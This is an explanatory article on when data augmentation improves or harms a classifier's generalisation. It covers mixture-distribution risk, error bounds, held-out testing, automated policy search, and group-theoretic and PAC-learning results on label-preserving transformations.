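# Principled and heuristic data augmentation: when generated training examples help a model generalise and when they make it worse

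## What data augmentation does to the training problem

Data augmentation enlarges a machine-learning training set with examples made from the ones already in it. Someone with 10,000 labelled photographs of animals can mirror each one and train on 20,000. *A survey on Image Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* (Shorten and Khoshgoftaar, 2019) traces the practice in image recognition back to LeNet-5, an early neural network for reading handwritten digits, and it is now routine. Augmentation often lowers a model's error but sometimes raises it. A few terms from the theory of classification are enough to explain how both can happen.

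### Risk and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat". In supervised learning, a training algorithm fits this function to correctly labelled examples.

A simple example is a sheet of paper ten centimetres wide with points scattered evenly over it. Points left of the 5 cm mark are dots and those right of it are crosses. A classifier takes a point's position as input and labels it "dot" or "cross", which divides the sheet into two regions. The line between them is the decision boundary, and the correct boundary is a vertical line at 5 cm.

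Let P stand for the distribution from which labelled examples come. A loss function ℓ scores each answer against the true label, and the risk of a classifier f is its expected loss on a fresh example:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. A classifier with its boundary at 4.4 cm misclassifies every point between 4.4 and 5 cm, which is 6% of the sheet, so its risk is 0.06.

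Nobody can compute this number in practice, because nobody knows P. The average loss over a training set, called the empirical risk, can be computed instead. Empirical risk minimisation, one of the two learning principles considered in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991), means choosing the classifier with the lowest empirical risk. Suppose the training set holds twenty points from the sheet, with the rightmost dot at 4.4 cm and the leftmost cross at 5.3 cm. Every vertical line between those two points classifies the whole training set correctly, so the empirical risk is zero both for the perfect classifier and for one that will be wrong 6% of the time.

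Flexible models have a worse problem, overfitting. Suppose someone has mislabelled a dot at 2 cm as a cross. A large neural network can fit this error by classifying a small region around that point as "cross". The empirical risk falls to zero, but the classifier is wrong about every genuine dot that later falls in that region. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) point out in *mixup* that a model with about as many parameters as there are training examples can minimise the empirical risk trivially by memorising them. The usual symptom of overfitting is a training error that keeps falling while the error on held-out examples starts to rise.

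### Three ways to make an example

More points near the 5 cm mark would narrow the gap in which the boundary could fall, and more dots around the mislabelled cross would increase the training error caused by drawing the island there. Augmentation is meant to supply such points without collecting new data.

The oldest method is to transform a real example and keep its label. The developers of AlexNet, the network that brought deep learning to the large ImageNet photograph collection, cut random patches of 224 by 224 pixels from each picture, mirrored them and shifted their colours. According to Shorten and Khoshgoftaar, this multiplied the training set by 2048, and the developers credited it with reducing the error rate by over 1%. Adding random noise to an example is a method of the same kind. On the sheet of paper, this means moving a dot by a millimetre or two and still labelling it a dot.

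Another way to generate a training example is to interpolate between two real ones. The best-known method, mixup, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, takes a weighted average of two inputs, with random weights λ and 1 − λ, and averages their labels with the same weights. With λ = 0.7, a photograph of a cat and one of a dog become a double exposure labelled 70% cat and 30% dog. In the original experiments, mixup cut the test error of a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, from 5.6% to 4.2%.

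The third source is a generator, a model that produces synthetic examples. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, trained four kinds of image generator using only the classifier's training set. Each generator took a class label as input, so every synthetic image came with a label. Kua and Song then added between 0.2 and 8 synthetic images per real one, across six datasets and four classifier designs. Accuracy rose in some combinations and fell in others.

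### A mixture in place of P

Suppose the training set gains α made-up examples for every real one, and let G be the distribution of the made-up ones. An example picked at random from the enlarged set then comes from the mixture

Q = P/(1+α) + αG/(1+α).

Half the training set is real at α = 1, and one ninth is real at α = 8. Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, and later Kua and Song write down this mixture for generators, but it also fits mirroring and mixup. For mirroring, G is the distribution of examples drawn from P and then flipped. For mixup, it is the distribution of blends of two examples drawn from P. Many programs transform each image afresh whenever they load it instead of storing extra copies, and flipping with probability one half is then the case α = 1. Mixup in its published form trains only on blends, which puts all the weight on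 G, although at its weakest settings nearly every blend is almost identical to one of the two examples it was made from.

Because risk is an average, it splits the same way:

R_Q(f) = R_P(f)/(1+α) + αR_G(f)/(1+α).

Training on the augmented set therefore minimises an estimate of R_Q, while the person who will use the classifier may care only about R_P. On the sheet of paper, suppose the generator spreads its points evenly but labels everything right of 4 cm a cross, when the correct border is at 5 cm. A boundary at 5 cm misclassifies about a tenth of the generated points, and a boundary at 4 cm misclassifies about a tenth of the real ones. With one generated point for every two real ones, the mixed risk is 3.3% for the boundary at 5 cm and 6.7% for the boundary at 4 cm, so the correct boundary still has the lower risk. With two generated points for every real one, the two risks swap, and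 minimising the mixed risk selects the boundary at 4 cm, which raises the error on real points from zero to 10%. A larger training set in the same proportions would make that outcome more certain.

Augmentation provides more training examples, but the quantity being estimated is somewhat different. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) explains that when the distribution of transformations is badly chosen, the augmented risk is a poor estimate of the true risk, and the bias outweighs the benefit. *Data Augmentation Revisited* (2019) attributes the benefit to a low loss on the clean data, regardless of the loss on the augmented data.

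The direction in which G differs from P matters as well as the distance between them. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) shows this with two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of data. Shifting the clouds along the boundary of an already trained classifier changed the distribution but not the classifier's accuracy, which changed only when the clouds were shifted across the boundary.

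For transformations that keep the label, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk*, worked out exactly what the second objective contains. They used the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability q that the model gives to the correct label. If x′ is the transformed version of x, then

R_G(f) = R_P(f) + E[ln(q(y|x) / q(y|x′))].

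If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph and 0.6 on its mirror image, the pair adds ln(0.9/0.6), about 0.41, to the last term. The pair adds nothing if the two probabilities are equal. Minimising the augmented risk therefore encourages the model to treat an image and its transformed copy alike. Yang and colleagues add that this can do harm early in training, when it also flattens the features that best distinguish the classes.

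The strength of the transformation determines the trade-off between overfitting and bias. According to the analysis in *The geometry of invariant learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026), small transformations keep G close to P but do little to reduce overfitting, while large ones make the trained model depend less on individual training examples but introduce more bias.

### Data like the training data, and data unlike it

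People use augmentation for two purposes. The first is to lower the error on data like the training data, in which case the target distribution, on which the model will be judged, is P itself. The second is to lower the error on data that differ from P, such as blurred photographs, images from another hospital's scanner, or inputs that an attacker has tampered with. In the second case, error on P is the wrong objective, and moving the training distribution away from P can help if it moves towards the target.

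*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) measured both jobs by how many additional real images a model without augmentation would need to match a model with it. The networks were small by present standards. For a model with 50,000 real images, TrivialAug, which applies one random transformation from a list of fourteen on top of flips and crops, helped as much as about 100,000 extra images. Its benefit fell quickly as the real data grew. Mirroring alone helped less at that size but continued to help up to about 350,000 real images. When the same models were tested on corrupted images, the stronger recipes helped more than any number of additional clean images.

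*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) compared how several image augmentations affect robustness to corruption, adversarial attack and change of domain. The augmentations that consistently improved robustness produced many samples close to the original image. Whether an augmentation helps also depends on the target distribution. In *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026), an augmentation for network traffic classifiers raised accuracy on traffic unlike the training data but in some cases lowered it on traffic similar to the training data.

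### A 6 turned upside down

Shorten and Khoshgoftaar define the safety of an augmentation as how likely it is to preserve the label. In their example, rotations and flips are generally safe for telling cats from dogs, since an upside-down photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but unsafe for telling 6 from 9. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a program that copies the old label adds a 9 labelled "6" to the training data.

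In an idealised case, 6s and 9s are equally common and exact inversions of each other. If the program turns half of all digits upside down, half of the 9-shaped images in the training mixture will carry the label 6, and nothing in the training set will favour the right label over the wrong one.

Practitioners choose transformations to suit the images. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), a paper on training image classifiers, uses rotations for ordinary photographs but not for photographs of house numbers, calling rotation "a wrong invariance" for 6 and 9. It also drops sideways shifts for house numbers, because an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame looks like a 3. Orientation usually matters less in astronomy. *astromorph* (2026), which presents software for grouping astronomical images by shape, treats turning an image upside down as a serious change for scenes on Earth but a minor one in space,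 unless an external axis makes the orientation meaningful.

Whether an operation changes the label depends on its strength as well as its type. A 6 tilted by a few degrees is still a 6, and Kua and Song rotated their digit images by up to 10 degrees without this problem. Shorten and Khoshgoftaar even say that every image operation changes the label at some strength.

### Heuristic and principled augmentation

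Augmentation is heuristic when someone chooses it by habit, intuition or trial, without stating an assumption that implies it will help. Most augmentation is heuristic. *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes* (Huang, Orbanz and Austern, 2022) defines data augmentation as a range of heuristics and gives "more data is always better" as one common reason for using it. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found two rules of thumb in use, one favouring examples that resemble the real data and the other favouring variety. They tested over 200 augmentations on each of two datasets, and neither rule alone predicted which would help.

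Principled augmentation starts from a stated assumption about the data, or about the shift the model will encounter, and derives a claim about error from it. For example, if a photograph and its mirror image are equally likely under P and have the same label, then G equals P. Q therefore equals P as well, and the augmented objective is correct for every classifier and every α. Theorems on label-preserving transformations also quantify the gain from such an augmentation. A programmer who mirrors photographs only because it is common practice is using the same technique heuristically, since the distinction depends on the justification.

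The distinction between principled and heuristic augmentation also doesn't separate augmentations that work from those that fail. Zhang and colleagues motivated mixup with the idea that blended inputs should have blended labels. This is false in the sheet-of-paper example, where mixing a dot at 2 cm with a cross at 8 cm, three to one, gives a point at 3.5 cm labelled 75% dot, although every real point at 3.5 cm is a dot. Mixup still lowered the error in most of their experiments. The argument for mirroring holds only when a flip preserves the label, which it does not do for digits and other text.

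## The argument that ad hoc augmentation carries no guarantee

Heuristic augmentation often lowers the error. What it lacks is a reason, available before anyone tests the model, to expect that it will. The argument has four steps:

1. The users of a model will judge it by its risk under the target distribution, P.
2. Training on an augmented set minimises an estimate of the risk under another distribution, Q.
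3. Without an assumption that links P and Q, a low risk under Q implies nothing about the risk under P.
4. Someone who augments by habit or trial has stated no such assumption.

So nothing guarantees that a heuristic augmentation will help.

The third step needs a correction, because an augmented set usually still contains the real examples, which partly tie error on the set to error on real data. With α added examples for every real one, and a loss that is never negative, R_P(f) ≤ (1+α)·R_Q(f). A classifier with a 1% error on a half-real mixture therefore has at most a 2% error on real data. This doesn't show that augmentation helped, since a model trained without the added examples might have had an error of 1.5%. The inequality doesn't apply when the training set holds no real examples, as in mixup. When the added labels contradict the real ones, the bound is too high to be of much use,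 because every classifier has a high error on the mixture.

### How far apart the two risks can be

The simplest link is an assumption that P and Q are close. The total variation distance, d_TV(P, Q), is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then for every classifier f

|R_P(f) − R_Q(f)| ≤ M · d_TV(P, Q).

To prove this, note that the average of a quantity between 0 and M equals the integral, over t from 0 to M, of the probability that the quantity exceeds t. Hence

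R_P(f) − R_Q(f) = ∫₀ᴹ [P(ℓ > t) − Q(ℓ > t)] dt.

"The loss exceeds t" is an event, so the absolute value of the bracket is at most d_TV(P, Q). Integrating over an interval of length M gives the result.

Suppose, for example, that a camera at a farm gate photographs sheep 50% of the time, dogs 30% and foxes 20%. The farmer adds one generated picture for every real one, and the generated pictures are 30% sheep, 20% dogs and 50% foxes. The mixture is then 40% sheep, 25% dogs and 35% foxes. The mixture and the real distribution differ most on the event "the picture shows a fox", so the distance between them is 0.15. Suppose also that the classifier recognises sheep but can't tell dogs from foxes, so it must give both the same label.

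| Label for dogs and foxes | Error on real pictures (P) | Error on the mixture (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 20% | 35% |
| "fox" | 30% | 25% |

Neither error changes by more than 15 points between the columns, as the inequality requires. But training on the mixture still selects "fox", which raises the error on real pictures from 20% to 30%.

The inequality limits this damage. Applying it to the best classifier under P and to the best under Q shows that the excess risk can't exceed 2M·d_TV(P, Q), which is 30 points here. But it gives no reason to expect a gain, since even at a distance of zero it implies only that the two risks are equal.

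The inequality can also be very loose. Nearly every mixup blend looks like a double exposure, which is rare among real photographs, so the distance is close to 1 and the inequality allows any error. Yet mixup lowered the error in most of its original experiments. Nobody can calculate the distance for photographs anyway, because that requires knowing P.

Bouyahia and colleagues prove a bound for augmented training that has a distance term of the same kind. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average under P of the logarithm of P/Q. For error rates, their distance term is never smaller than the total variation distance, and for the farm pictures it is 16.5 points instead of 15. Because training sets are finite, their bound also has a term that grows with the information the trained model retains about the individual examples, and another that grows with what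 it retains about the particular random transformations.

### Finishing on clean data

*Data Augmentation Revisited*, by Zhuoxun He and co-authors, bounds the risk under P by the sum of three terms: the training loss on clean images, a term that shrinks as the number of augmented images grows, and a remainder due to the gap between clean and augmented data. The paper calls it reasonable to assume that the remainder is small, but this assumption is the link missing from step 3. The second term treats M transformed copies of each of N photographs as M × N independent examples, although copies of the same photograph are not independent.

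Their measurements are more useful than the bound. They trained a mid-sized network with mixup on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. After training, its average cross-entropy loss was 1.356 on the blended images and 0.098 on the clean training images. About 0.5 of the loss on the blends is unavoidable, because even a perfect prediction has a nonzero loss when the label is 70% cat and 30% dog. With AutoAugment, a recipe found by automated search, the loss was 0.245 on the augmented images and 0.0009 on the clean ones.

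He et al. proposed switching off strong augmentation for the last part of training and keeping only flips and crops. After 400 passes through the data with mixup, 50 passes with only flips and crops reduced the loss on clean training images from 0.098 to 0.0024 and raised test accuracy from 78.95% to 80.85%. A larger network gained about as much, from 82.11% to 84.25%. On ImageNet the gains were only 0.13 to 0.39 percentage points, and accuracy did not improve in one combination on CIFAR-10.

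Two of their other results fit the four-step argument well. Training with AutoAugment for 1,000 passes instead of 400 lowered test accuracy from 79.33% to 78.16%, and a clean finish then raised it to 80.38%. They also reused ImageNet classifiers as the starting point for object detection, where a model must locate things as well as name them. Mixup had made the classifier better at ImageNet, but it reduced the detection score from 72.0 to 67.4 out of 100, while with a clean finish the score was 73.3. He and co-authors suggest that the strong augmentations, designed for classification, had made the network insensitive to location.

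Xu, Noy and colleagues (2020), in *WeMix*, supply a theory for a similar two-stage schedule. Let δ be the largest distance between an input's correct label and the label that the augmentation gives it. For training on augmented data alone, their upper bound on the excess risk is proportional to δ², however many examples the augmentation produces. Their bound for training on n real examples shrinks roughly as log(n)/n, so it eventually becomes lower. They conclude that real data is the better choice when δ is large, although comparing two upper bounds does not prove which error is lower. They also derive a better bound for training on augmented data and then on real data. That proof assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the loss to have a steeper slope the further it is above its minimum. Other researchers have found evidence that some networks satisfy this condition, but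 users have no practical way to check whether their own do.

### The held-out test

A practitioner may answer that she needs no theorem, because she can test the model on examples that she kept out of training. This is a good answer. Hoeffding's inequality states that for n independent held-out examples from P,

Pr(|measured error − R_P(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 10,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136. With 95% confidence, the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. The calculation requires no assumptions about the augmentation, the network or the training method.

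An improvement is the difference between two error rates, each with its own margin. Covering both models at once widens each margin to about 1.5 points, so a measured gain could be off by as much as 3 points. But Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an error rate near 50%. At an error rate of 5%, the ordinary binomial calculation gives a margin of about 0.4 points, so mixup's 1.4-point gain on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

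A test on held-out examples guarantees nothing before training. It is valid only if those examples come from the distribution on which users will judge the model and the choice of model does not depend on the test results.

### Searching over many augmentations

Automated search makes the second condition harder to meet. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) searched for policies made up of five sub-policies, each with two image operations in sequence. Each operation is one of 16, such as rotation or a change of brightness, with one of 10 strengths and one of 11 probabilities, which gives about 2.9 × 10³² possible policies. A controller network proposed a policy, a small classifier trained with it, and the classifier's validation accuracy served as the controller's reward. The controller tried about 15,000 policies per dataset. The search for CIFAR-10 took 5,000 hours of processor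 time and used only 4,000 training images.

If someone fixes k candidates beforehand and scores them all on the same test set, Hoeffding's inequality still holds for all of them together once 2k replaces 2 on the right-hand side. With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the margins are:

| Candidates | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 15,000 | 2.6 |
| 2.9 × 10³² | 6.3 |

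AutoAugment's controller chose each policy using earlier scores, so its candidates were not fixed beforehand. This matters because, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, models built with knowledge of earlier test results are no longer independent of the test data. In the worst case, testing k models on the same n images can bias the measured error by as much as √(k/n), according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019). For 15,000 trials on 10,000 images, that is more than 100%. A fresh test set at every step would restore the guarantee, but by the formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), keeping a 1.4-point margin would take some 34,000 images per step, or about 500 million in all.

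The last row of the table avoids this problem by using a margin that holds for every policy in the space. That margin also holds for whichever policy the controller chooses, provided that everything else in training, including the random seed, is fixed. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same idea to derive guarantees for adaptive choices from their description length. The drawback is that the margin is wide. AutoAugment's published policies each combine the five best policies found into one, and a list long enough to include every such combination widens the margin to about 14 points.

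A solution that takes less compute is to choose the policy on one held-out set and test it once on another. Cubuk and colleagues set aside a separate validation set for their search. The final test gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen policy's error, but the search may still have picked a poor policy. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed large collections of searches over general training settings. In about one run in ten, the setting with the best validation score did worse on test data than the default or the first one tried. That count excludes runs with almost no improvement to lose.

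In practice, reusing test data has done less harm than it could in the worst case. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that a typical pair was right or wrong together on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When models are this similar, a search among them is less likely to select one that scored well by luck.

AutoAugment also turned out not to need such a large search. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduced the policy to two numbers, which set how many random operations to apply to each image and how strongly. That leaves about 100 candidates. RandAugment matched AutoAugment's 98.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the paper's largest network, and beat it on ImageNet with a different network, by 85.0% to 84.4%. *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2021) likewise judged RandAugment as good as the elaborate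 searches or better.

RandAugment also showed that the best augmentation strength increased with the size of the network and of the training set. A search on a small substitute task, with a small network and 4,000 images, therefore finds a strength that suits that task but not the full one. In *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020), classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 made fewer errors as the probability of augmenting each image rose, but only up to a point, after which they made more.

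AutoAugment also illustrates the first condition. Its best model had an error of 1.5% on the original CIFAR-10 test set and 4.4% on a new one, even though the new set's makers had carefully followed the original procedure. Two earlier models did worse on the new set, with errors of 7.0% and 7.7%. Mania and colleagues report that overfitting to the old test set contributed little or nothing to such drops. A slight difference between the two distributions is the more likely cause, and no margin calculated from the original set accounts for it.

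### What theory can deliver in practice

Even with a theorem, a user may have no useful guarantee about a deep network's error. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, describe the available bounds on this error as typically vacuous, impossible to compute or restricted to particular kinds of model. A vacuous bound is one like "the error is at most 100%". The classical method produces vacuous bounds because it bounds the worst gap between training error and true error over all possible settings of the network's parameters, and in a large network some of those settings memorise random noise. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) cites a proof that any bound of this type, over a set of models fixed without regard to the data, must be vacuous in deep learning. If a principled augmentation is supported only by such a bound, its user knows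 no more about the model's error than the user of a heuristic one.

Newer bounds are much tighter. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a bound within 8.0 points of the measured test error for a standard network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They trained the network on part of the data and classified each remaining image by its nearest neighbours in the network's last layer. Their bound adds the error of this nearest-neighbour rule, how often the rule disagrees with the network, and how often the network disagrees with one trained on all the data, each with a margin for sampling.

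The three main quantities in this bound are measured on data outside the training set, and the theorem holds whether the augmentation was principled or heuristic. A gap of 8 points is too large for choosing between augmentations whose effects differ by one or two points.

Theory is more useful when it examines the effect of an assumption. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) derives a formula that closely approximates the test error under almost any augmentation, including one that changes the distribution or the labels. The formula applies to models in which only the last layer is trained, with squared error as the loss, and it requires statistics of the true distribution that a user would not know. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, augmentation could make the trained model much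 less sensitive to the particular training sample without steadily increasing its bias.

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) provides related evidence, though from a symmetry built into the network instead of augmentation. It compares two networks of about 1.45 million parameters, one of which has an eightfold rotational symmetry. The symmetric network had the better computed bound on randomly rotated digits, but this advantage disappeared on upright digits, where the assumption of symmetry is false.

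### Degrees of guarantee

"Guarantee" therefore has to be a matter of degree.

| What supports the augmentation | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof from an assumption that the user can check | Shuffling the order in which a file lists a molecule's atoms, both in training and in use | The size of the gain |
| A proof from an assumption that the user cannot check | Augmented training with a clean finish, under the conditions of Xu and colleagues | Whether the conditions hold for this network |
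| A measurement on held-out data | A RandAugment setting chosen on one set of images and tested once on another | Whether future inputs come from the same distribution |
| Nothing | Reusing a mixup-trained classifier for object detection without testing it | Whether it helps or harms |

In the first example, shuffling makes every order equally likely, so the assumption holds by construction. Assumptions about photographs can rarely be guaranteed this way. A single test on 10,000 fresh images from the right source usually justifies more confidence than a proof whose conditions nobody can check. However, the test can be run only after training, and its result applies only to the model tested.

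## What can be proved when a transformation never changes the label

Theorists have proved the most about augmentation for exact symmetry, where a known set of transformations never changes the correct label. Some of their theorems assume only this symmetry of the labels. Others assume that the whole distribution is symmetric, so that transformed copies are also as common in real data as the originals. Aerial photographs from planes flying in random directions satisfy both assumptions under rotation. Holiday photographs satisfy only the assumption about labels, because hardly any are upside down.

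### Groups and orbits

A set of transformations is a group if it includes the transformation that does nothing, if applying any two in succession has the same effect as applying one in the set, and if each can be undone by one in the set. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, but random crops don't, because no crop can restore the missing edges of a picture.

The orbit of an input is the set of everything the group can turn it into. For example, the orbit of a square photograph under these rotations is the photograph in its four orientations. Every possible input belongs to exactly one orbit.

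### Why averaging over an orbit helps

If a training program applies a new random transformation each time it loads an example, it in effect minimises the average loss over the example's orbit, which is the set of all its transformed versions. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) prove in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that if the transformations leave the data distribution unchanged, this average is a better estimate of the risk than the loss on the original examples alone.

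Take a fixed classifier f, and let ℓ(X) be its loss on a labelled example X drawn from P. Draw a transformation g uniformly from the group, and let ℓ̄(X) be the average of ℓ(gX) over all g. If the distribution is symmetric, gX has the distribution P, just as X does. Therefore

E[ℓ̄(X)] = E[ℓ(gX)] = E[ℓ(X)] = R_P(f),

and averaging adds no bias. The law of total variance splits the variance of the loss into a part between orbits and a part within them:

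Var ℓ(X) = Var ℓ̄(X) + E[Var_g ℓ(gX)].

The last term can't be negative, so the orbit average never varies more than the loss on a single example. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020), by Clare Lyle and co-authors, describes this as a form of Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard way of improving an estimate by averaging out irrelevant variation.

Suppose a classifier of aerial photographs is right in every orientation for half of all scenes, and wrong in exactly one of the four orientations for the other half. Its error rate is 12.5%. The loss on one photograph is 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.109, while the average loss over a photograph and its three rotated copies is 0 or 0.25, with a variance of 0.016. Those four images therefore estimate the error rate as precisely as seven independent photographs. They are more informative than four independent photographs because a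 mistake in one orientation rules out mistakes in the other three. If the classifier's mistakes instead always affected all four orientations of a scene, the rotated copies would not make the estimate any more precise.

A better estimate of each classifier's risk doesn't guarantee that training will find a better classifier. Chen and colleagues consider models with a fixed number of parameters, a well-behaved loss and a single best parameter setting. They prove that, as the number of examples grows, the parameters found with augmentation scatter no more widely around the best setting than those found without it. The gain is largest when the gradient of the loss, which determines how each example moves the parameters, varies a lot along an orbit.

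Chen and colleagues also prove that, for losses between 0 and 1, augmentation never increases the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. A standard upper bound on the excess risk includes this quantity, but such bounds are usually too loose to be informative for large networks. In the paper's experiment on CIFAR-10, flips and crops raised the accuracy of a mid-sized network, and helped more when the network had only half of the training images.

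### When transformed inputs are rare

The proof that averaging adds no bias fails for photographs that are nearly always upright. Suppose the classifier in the example will be used only on upright photographs, and all its mistakes are on upside-down ones. Its true error is zero, but its average error over the orbits is 12.5%. Adding more photographs doesn't remove this bias. If no classifier in the model class is right in every orientation, training on the average may select one that trades accuracy on upright photographs for accuracy on upside-down ones.

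Chen and colleagues extend their analysis to distributions that are only approximately symmetric. They bound the bias using a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the examples must move to turn the original distribution into the transformed one. Augmentation then lowers the variance but adds some bias, so it may not help overall. Parts of the variance result also hold for irreversible transformations such as crops, provided they too leave the distribution unchanged.

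### A small sample of a large group

Some groups of transformations are too large to use in full. For example, a file can list the atoms of a 20-atom molecule in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. In *Data Augmentation*, Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026) prove that a random sample from such a group can give nearly the same benefit as the whole group.

Their proof concerns a classical method that fits a function by estimating r coefficients from n examples. Let r₀ be the number of coefficients needed to describe only the symmetric functions. Without augmentation, noise in the data causes an error of about r/n, in suitable units. Averaging over the whole group removes every part of the noise that isn't symmetric and leaves an error of about r₀/n. Averaging over k random transformations leaves the symmetric part of the noise as it is and divides the rest by k, because independent random transformations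 of that part are uncorrelated. The error is then about

r₀/n + (r − r₀)/(kn).

With r = 1,000, r₀ = 10 and n = 10,000, the error is 0.1 without augmentation, 0.001 with the whole group and 0.002 with 100 random transformations. The size of the group doesn't appear in the formula, and about r/r₀ transformations are enough. Tahmasebi and colleagues calculate that a single sample of transformations can be reused for every function in the class if it is larger by only a logarithmic factor.

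They also prove that if the class of functions is rich enough, augmentation with anything less than the whole group can't make the fitted function exactly symmetric. Like Chen and colleagues, they assume in their theorems on error that the inputs have a symmetric distribution.

### When only the labels are symmetric

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) drop that assumption in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*. They require only that all inputs in the orbit of a natural example (one drawn from P) have the same correct label. PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory studies how many examples a learner needs for its error to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

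The learner has a class of hypotheses, which are the classifiers it can choose from. Augmentation here means adding every transformed copy of every training example and then choosing the hypothesis that fits the enlarged set best. Shao and colleagues distinguish three settings:

- In the invariantly realisable setting, some hypothesis is right on all natural examples and all their transformed copies.
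- In the relaxed realisable setting, some hypothesis is right on all natural examples, but it may be wrong on transformed copies that never occur naturally.
- In the agnostic setting, there may be no hypothesis that is right on all natural examples.

The usual measure of the size of a hypothesis class is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Without knowledge of symmetry, a learner needs on the order of VC/ε examples. Shao and colleagues define two smaller quantities. The VC dimension across orbits counts only points from different orbits. The VC dimension of orbits also requires each labelling to come from a hypothesis that gives every input in an orbit the same label.

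Consider 1,000 upright images, each with four rotations, and a network flexible enough to give all 4,000 pictures any combination of labels. Its VC dimension is 4,000, and both of the other dimensions are 1,000. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ, the results are:

| Setting | Examples needed with augmentation | Examples needed by the best learner |
|---|---|---|
| Invariantly realisable | At most (dimension across orbits)/ε | (Dimension of orbits)/ε |
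| Relaxed realisable | Sometimes far more than plain training needs | (Dimension across orbits)/ε |
| Agnostic | Sometimes far more than plain training needs | (Dimension across orbits)/ε² |

Augmentation helps in the invariantly realisable setting because every point in an example's orbit has the same label, and the augmented set gives the learner those labelled points. Shao and colleagues show that the advantage over plain training is real, not only a difference between two upper bounds. For any hypothesis class, they construct a group for which the dimension across orbits is at most 5, but every learner that doesn't know the group needs on the order of VC/ε examples.

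For a large network, however, the theorem guarantees little. If the network can fit any labels, its dimension across orbits equals the number of orbits, so the guarantee applies only when the training set is larger than the number of orbits.

### Why augmentation is not optimal even there

Augmentation uses the symmetry of the training examples but ignores the symmetry of the example to be classified. A case based on a construction by Shao and colleagues shows the disadvantage of this. The inputs are the whole numbers from −10 to 10, excluding zero, and the transformation flips the sign. Each hypothesis assigns the label 1 to exactly five of the positive numbers and 0 to every other input. One of these hypotheses is correct, and the natural examples include only the five positive numbers that it labels 0.

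Suppose the learner has seen two of these five numbers. Augmentation adds their negatives, also labelled 0, but every hypothesis already labels those negatives correctly. The learner must still choose a hypothesis that labels five of the eight remaining positive numbers 1. If it chooses at random, it mislabels on average nearly two of the three unseen natural numbers.

A better learner uses the test example itself to work out the label. If 7 is a natural example, it has the same true label as −7. Every hypothesis labels −7 as 0, so the label of 7 must also be 0. This learner makes no mistakes and needs no training data, which is consistent with the dimension of orbits being zero in this example. Its rule "always 0" is not one of the available hypotheses, and Shao and colleagues prove that any learner restricted to those hypotheses has the same weakness as augmentation. They suggest that their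 result gives some theoretical support to methods that adapt a model to each test input.

### How augmentation can select the worst hypothesis

In the relaxed setting, augmentation can do worse than no augmentation. Suppose the natural examples are x = 1 and x = 2, equally common and both labelled 0. The transformation flips the sign, so augmentation adds −1 and −2 with the label 0. There are only two hypotheses.

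| Input | Correct label | "1 if x is negative" | "1 if x is positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (natural) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 (added) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 (added) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Error on natural data | | 0% | 100% |
| Error on augmented data | | 50% | 50% |

Without augmentation, the learner finds the perfect hypothesis, "1 if x is negative", from a single example. On the augmented data, that hypothesis ties with "1 if x is positive", even though all the added labels are correct. The learner may therefore choose the second hypothesis, which is wrong on every natural example. More training data doesn't break the tie, because augmentation also adds the negative of every new example, with the same label.

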